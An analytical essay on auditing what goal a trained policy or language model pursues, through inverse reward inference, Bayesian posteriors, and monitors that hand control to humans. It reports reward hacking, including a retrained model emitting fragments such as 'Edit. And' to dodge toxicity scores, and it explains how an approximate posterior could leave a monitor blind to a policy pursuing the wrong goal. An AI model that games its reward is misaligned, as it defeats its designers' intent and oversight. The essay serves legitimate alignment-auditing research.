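The internal signals of Trinh and colleagues' CoinRun agent gave no useful warning when the coin was in the wrong place. An observer could still study what a trained policy does and compute a distribution over the goals it might be pursuing. Researchers have started to do this with language models by treating the model's replies as demonstrations and looking for a reward function that would explain them.

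### Replies as demonstrations

A language model picks up most of its habits before any reward training, so its replies alone say little about the reward. Auditors therefore compare the model before and after that training. Training from human feedback usually maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original model. If training finds the exact optimum, the probability of reply y to prompt x becomes

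P_after(y | x) = P_before(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

R(x, y) = β log [P_after(y | x) / P_before(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that the last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when an auditor compares two replies to the same prompt. Suppose a model gave replies A and B equally often before training, and gives A 80% of the time and B 20% afterwards. With β = 1, the reward for A exceeds the reward for B by log 4, or about 1.39.

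The formula yields a reward for any "before" and "after" pair, even if the model was never trained on a fixed reward. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) recovers a reward for each word or word fragment from models that learned only by imitating examples. So extracting a reward from a model is not evidence that the model pursues one.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, applied the idea to two small language models with 70 million and 410 million weights. They trained both to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then trained only a single layer on top of the original model's activations to score the trained model's text above the original's. The resulting reward functions classified test sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger. Retraining the original models on these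 rewards reduced toxicity about as much as training on the classifier had.

Each reward function is a single estimate with no measure of uncertainty. Joselowitz and colleagues saved one after each of 60 training passes and found that several sorted the sentences equally well but assigned quite different scores. They see this variety as a strength because users can choose the version that suits them or combine several. But 60 snapshots of one training run are not a posterior, because the snapshots are not weighted by how well they explain the replies. The method also needs the reward training to have worked. When that training had barely changed the smaller model's toxicity, the inferred reward was no better than chance.

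### A posterior over the trained goal

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, replace the single estimate with a distribution. Their method works like this:

1. For each prompt, collect one continuation of about 20 tokens from the original model and one from the trained model.
2. Convert each continuation o into a list of numbers, φ(o), by averaging the language model's internal states over the text. This conversion stays fixed.
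3. Assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, R(o) = θ · φ(o), and give each weight in θ a bell-curve prior centred on 0.
4. Treat every pair as a choice in favour of the trained model's continuation over the original's.
5. Approximate the posterior with a separate bell curve for each weight. An optimizer adjusts the centres and widths so that they explain the choices without moving too far from the prior, a technique called variational inference.
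6. Divide the pairs into five rounds, and use the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

The likelihood in step 4 is the Bradley–Terry model, the formula for the maze agents' preference scores, with rewards in place of the scores. A fixed number α multiplies the difference between the two rewards and sets how reliably the choices follow the reward.

Bou and colleagues tested the method on language models of up to 8 billion weights, again trained against a toxicity classifier. For a model with 1 billion weights, the average inferred reward favoured the trained model's continuation in 75.2% of pairs, and it ranked a non-toxic text above a toxic one 83% of the time. For the 8-billion-weight model, the figures were 77.3% and 92%. The paper also reports well-calibrated probabilities for the pairs, with an average squared error of 0.053. This is inconsistent with being wrong on 24.8%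 of pairs, because each wrong pick adds at least 0.25 to the total squared error, so the average should be at least 0.062. The two figures may come from different sets of pairs.

### Noise and ignorance

A posterior lets the auditor separate two reasons for doubt about which text the trained model would prefer. The texts may be about equally good under every plausible reward function, or the plausible reward functions may disagree. Bou and colleagues separate them with a standard identity:

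total uncertainty = average uncertainty under each reward function + information the answer would give about θ

The first term on the right measures noise and the second measures ignorance. Suppose the posterior has two equally likely reward functions. In each row below, the auditor's overall probability that text A is preferred to text B is 50%.

| Probability that A is preferred, under each reward function | Total uncertainty (bits) | Noise | Ignorance |
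|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 1 and 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

More evidence about the model's goal would reduce only the ignorance. In the audit of the 1-billion-weight model, the ignorance about single texts was 0.068 after five rounds, compared with 0.127 in an audit with one round.

Bou and colleagues also inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts to test whether the posterior could be used to detect that the resulting text was unreliable. They measured how often each score was higher for text from an altered prompt than for text from an unaltered one, where 50% is chance. The figure was about 57% for a toxicity classifier, 63% to 71% for the average inferred reward, and 86% to 88% for the spread of the reward across the posterior.

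This spread is useful for detecting unfamiliar text, but it is weaker evidence about the goal than it seems. Bou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.989 between the spread and a text's distance from the training data, and they take it as evidence of real ambiguity about the reward. Much of that correlation arises because the reward is a weighted sum with uncertain weights, so larger feature values automatically produce a larger spread. In this respect the measure resembles the anomaly detector that Trinh and colleagues tried in CoinRun.

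### What the narrowing shows

Bou and colleagues' main evidence that the rounds reduce ambiguity is the log-determinant of the posterior, which here is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. A lower number means a narrower posterior. It fell from −196 after one round to −897 after five, which they describe as a dramatic reduction. But the 1-billion-weight model's internal states have 2,048 numbers, so the change is spread over 2,048 weights, and the typical standard deviation fell only from about 0.95 to 0.80. The 8-billion-weight model had a lower total, −1,285, but spread over 4,096 weights. Its typical standard deviation is about 0.86, so its posterior is wider per weight than the smaller model's after five rounds.

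Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the evidence arrives in one batch or five. If the single-round audit used all the pairs, the extra narrowing must come from the approximation. If it used only a fifth of them, the narrowing is the ordinary effect of more data.

The separate bell curves in step 5 can also hide the doubt that matters most. Suppose an audit of the coin game's policy uses one feature for reaching the coin and another for reaching the right-hand end. In training levels, every run to the right has both features, so the runs provide evidence only about the sum of the two weights. If each weight has a prior standard deviation of 1 and the evidence fixes the sum to within about 0.1, the difference between the weights still has a standard deviation of about 1.4 in the exact posterior. This difference determines which way the policy would run in the test level.

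Two independent normal distributions can't represent weights whose sum is known but whose difference is not. Variational inference gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.1, so the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.14, ten times too small. The log-determinant would fall sharply, and the auditor would conclude that the policy values the coin and the right-hand end almost equally. In the test level, the auditor would attribute nearly all of its uncertainty to noise. A language model's features are often correlated too, so an audit could lose the same information there.

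### Retraining, and what made the test favourable

As a last check, Bou and colleagues retrained the original model with the inferred reward in place of the classifier. With the reward inferred after one round of evidence, the model learned to reward hack, which means it scored well without doing what the reward stood for. It avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". From the second round on, its replies were fluent and toxicity fell by an amount comparable to the drop under the classifier, so the inferred reward captures much of what the model learned from the classifier. The retraining used only the posterior average, though, so the new model learned nothing about the auditor's uncertainty.

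Several conditions made success more likely. The auditors knew the training reward and could compare their answer with it. Each reply was short and ended the episode, so they didn't have to work out the value of later actions, which takes most of the computation in a maze. Toxicity is also easy to express as a weighted sum of a language model's features. Helpfulness was harder. The average inferred reward was higher for the trained model's reply in about 73% of pairs, and moving from 1 billion to 8 billion weights hardly helped.

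Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) relaxed the last condition in *IR³*. They trained a neural network to pick out the trained model's reply among five candidates, where the other four came from the original model. Across five training rewards, the rank correlation between the inferred and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. They also broke the inferred reward down into features and looked for those unusually active in replies already labelled as reward hacking. Suppressing these features reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%. But the method again produces a single reward function, and it needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so it would be poorly suited to finding a kind of hacking that nobody expected.

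All three studies count an audit as successful if it recovers the training reward. This check makes sense when the policy has learned to pursue that reward. In CoinRun, agents were rewarded for reaching the coin but ran to the right-hand end of the level, so an audit that recovered the coin would have been wrong about the policy.

### Goal or error

An auditor who sees a policy run away from the coin could conclude that it doesn't want the coin, or that it wants it and is bad at finding it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot settle such questions. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns R into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits a policy π if p(R) = π.

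Their theorem is that every reward function fits every policy, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because the planner can be "follow π, whatever the reward is". For a policy that always runs right in the coin game, all of these descriptions fit:

| Goal | How the policy pursues it |
|---|---|
| Reach the right-hand end | Perfectly |
| Reach the coin | Perfectly when the coin is on the right, and wrongly whenever it is on the left |
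| Avoid the right-hand end | By always choosing the worst action |
| None | By running right regardless of any goal |

Watching the policy in more levels would not help, because the descriptions agree about what it does in every level. Skalse and colleagues' advice to collect data in several environments works only if the observer already knows how the agent turns goals into actions. The likelihood of the behaviour under a goal is an average over planners, so the observer needs a prior over planners to compute it.

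Choosing the simplest description does not reliably pick out the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. They prove that, in any reasonable programming language, reversing both the goal and the planner adds almost nothing to this length, so the third row of the table is about as simple as the first. Pairs with empty goals are also among the simplest. But they argue that any description of a human being that people would accept has to be long, because it must record many specific biases. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for chocolate more than how much they will pay for wine. They support this claim with examples, not a proof.

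They conclude that an observer needs beliefs about what counts as a plausible goal or a mistake, which they call normative assumptions, and that observation cannot supply them. The audits of language models make several such assumptions. One is that the trained model's replies serve its goal better than the original model's, which rules out reversed and empty goals. Another is that departures from the goal are random. Bou and colleagues also assume that α is known. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests checking inferred rewards against models of human thinking, which make different assumptions.

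These assumptions are more secure for a trained network than for a person, because engineers know that training pushed the network towards higher reward. They are good grounds for inferring what training rewarded, but weaker grounds for inferring what the network pursues in new situations, where a systematic blind spot would look to the auditor like a preference.

Looking inside the agent may help an observer tell apart goals that lead to the same action. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose because of his manner. Either way she calls, but a program that computes the odds from the cards differs from one that computes them from Bob's behaviour. The observer can use this difference only if they know what the program's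 variables stand for. Mini and colleagues worked this out for the cheese channels in their maze network, but did not find how the network weighs the cheese against the corner.

### Whose uncertainty is it?

The auditor holds the posterior, and the policy's actions do not depend on it. Training left open whether the designer wanted the coin, and the auditor's posterior does not settle this, because evidence that the policy pursues the right-hand end is not evidence about what the designer wanted.

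The posterior could still change what happens if a monitor used it to stop the policy. Suppose the designer wants the coin, the auditor assigns probability r to the policy pursuing the right-hand end, and handing the decision to the designer reduces the reward by 0.2. In the test level, the monitor should then hand over the decision whenever r is above 0.1, which is also the threshold for an agent that can ask. This works even if the policy has not been trained to ask.

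If the monitor doesn't know what the designer wants, it needs a second posterior, over her goals. With even odds on the two goals, the policy is right half the time no matter how well the auditor understands it. Letting it run is then worth 0, so the monitor should hand over even if r is exactly 0 or 1.

Bou and colleagues use their posterior to flag text on which the inferred reward is unreliable, but they did not test a rule that stops the model or calls in a person. Beigi and colleagues use their inferred reward to repair a model by retraining it. Trinh and colleagues did hand control to an expert, but they based the decision on signals from the policy and did not estimate its goal. A monitor that used a reward posterior to decide when to hand over control would depend on the auditor's list of goals and assumptions about error. If the auditor's approximation put too much probability on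 the policy being after the coin, r would stay below 0.1 and the monitor would let the policy pursue the wrong goal.
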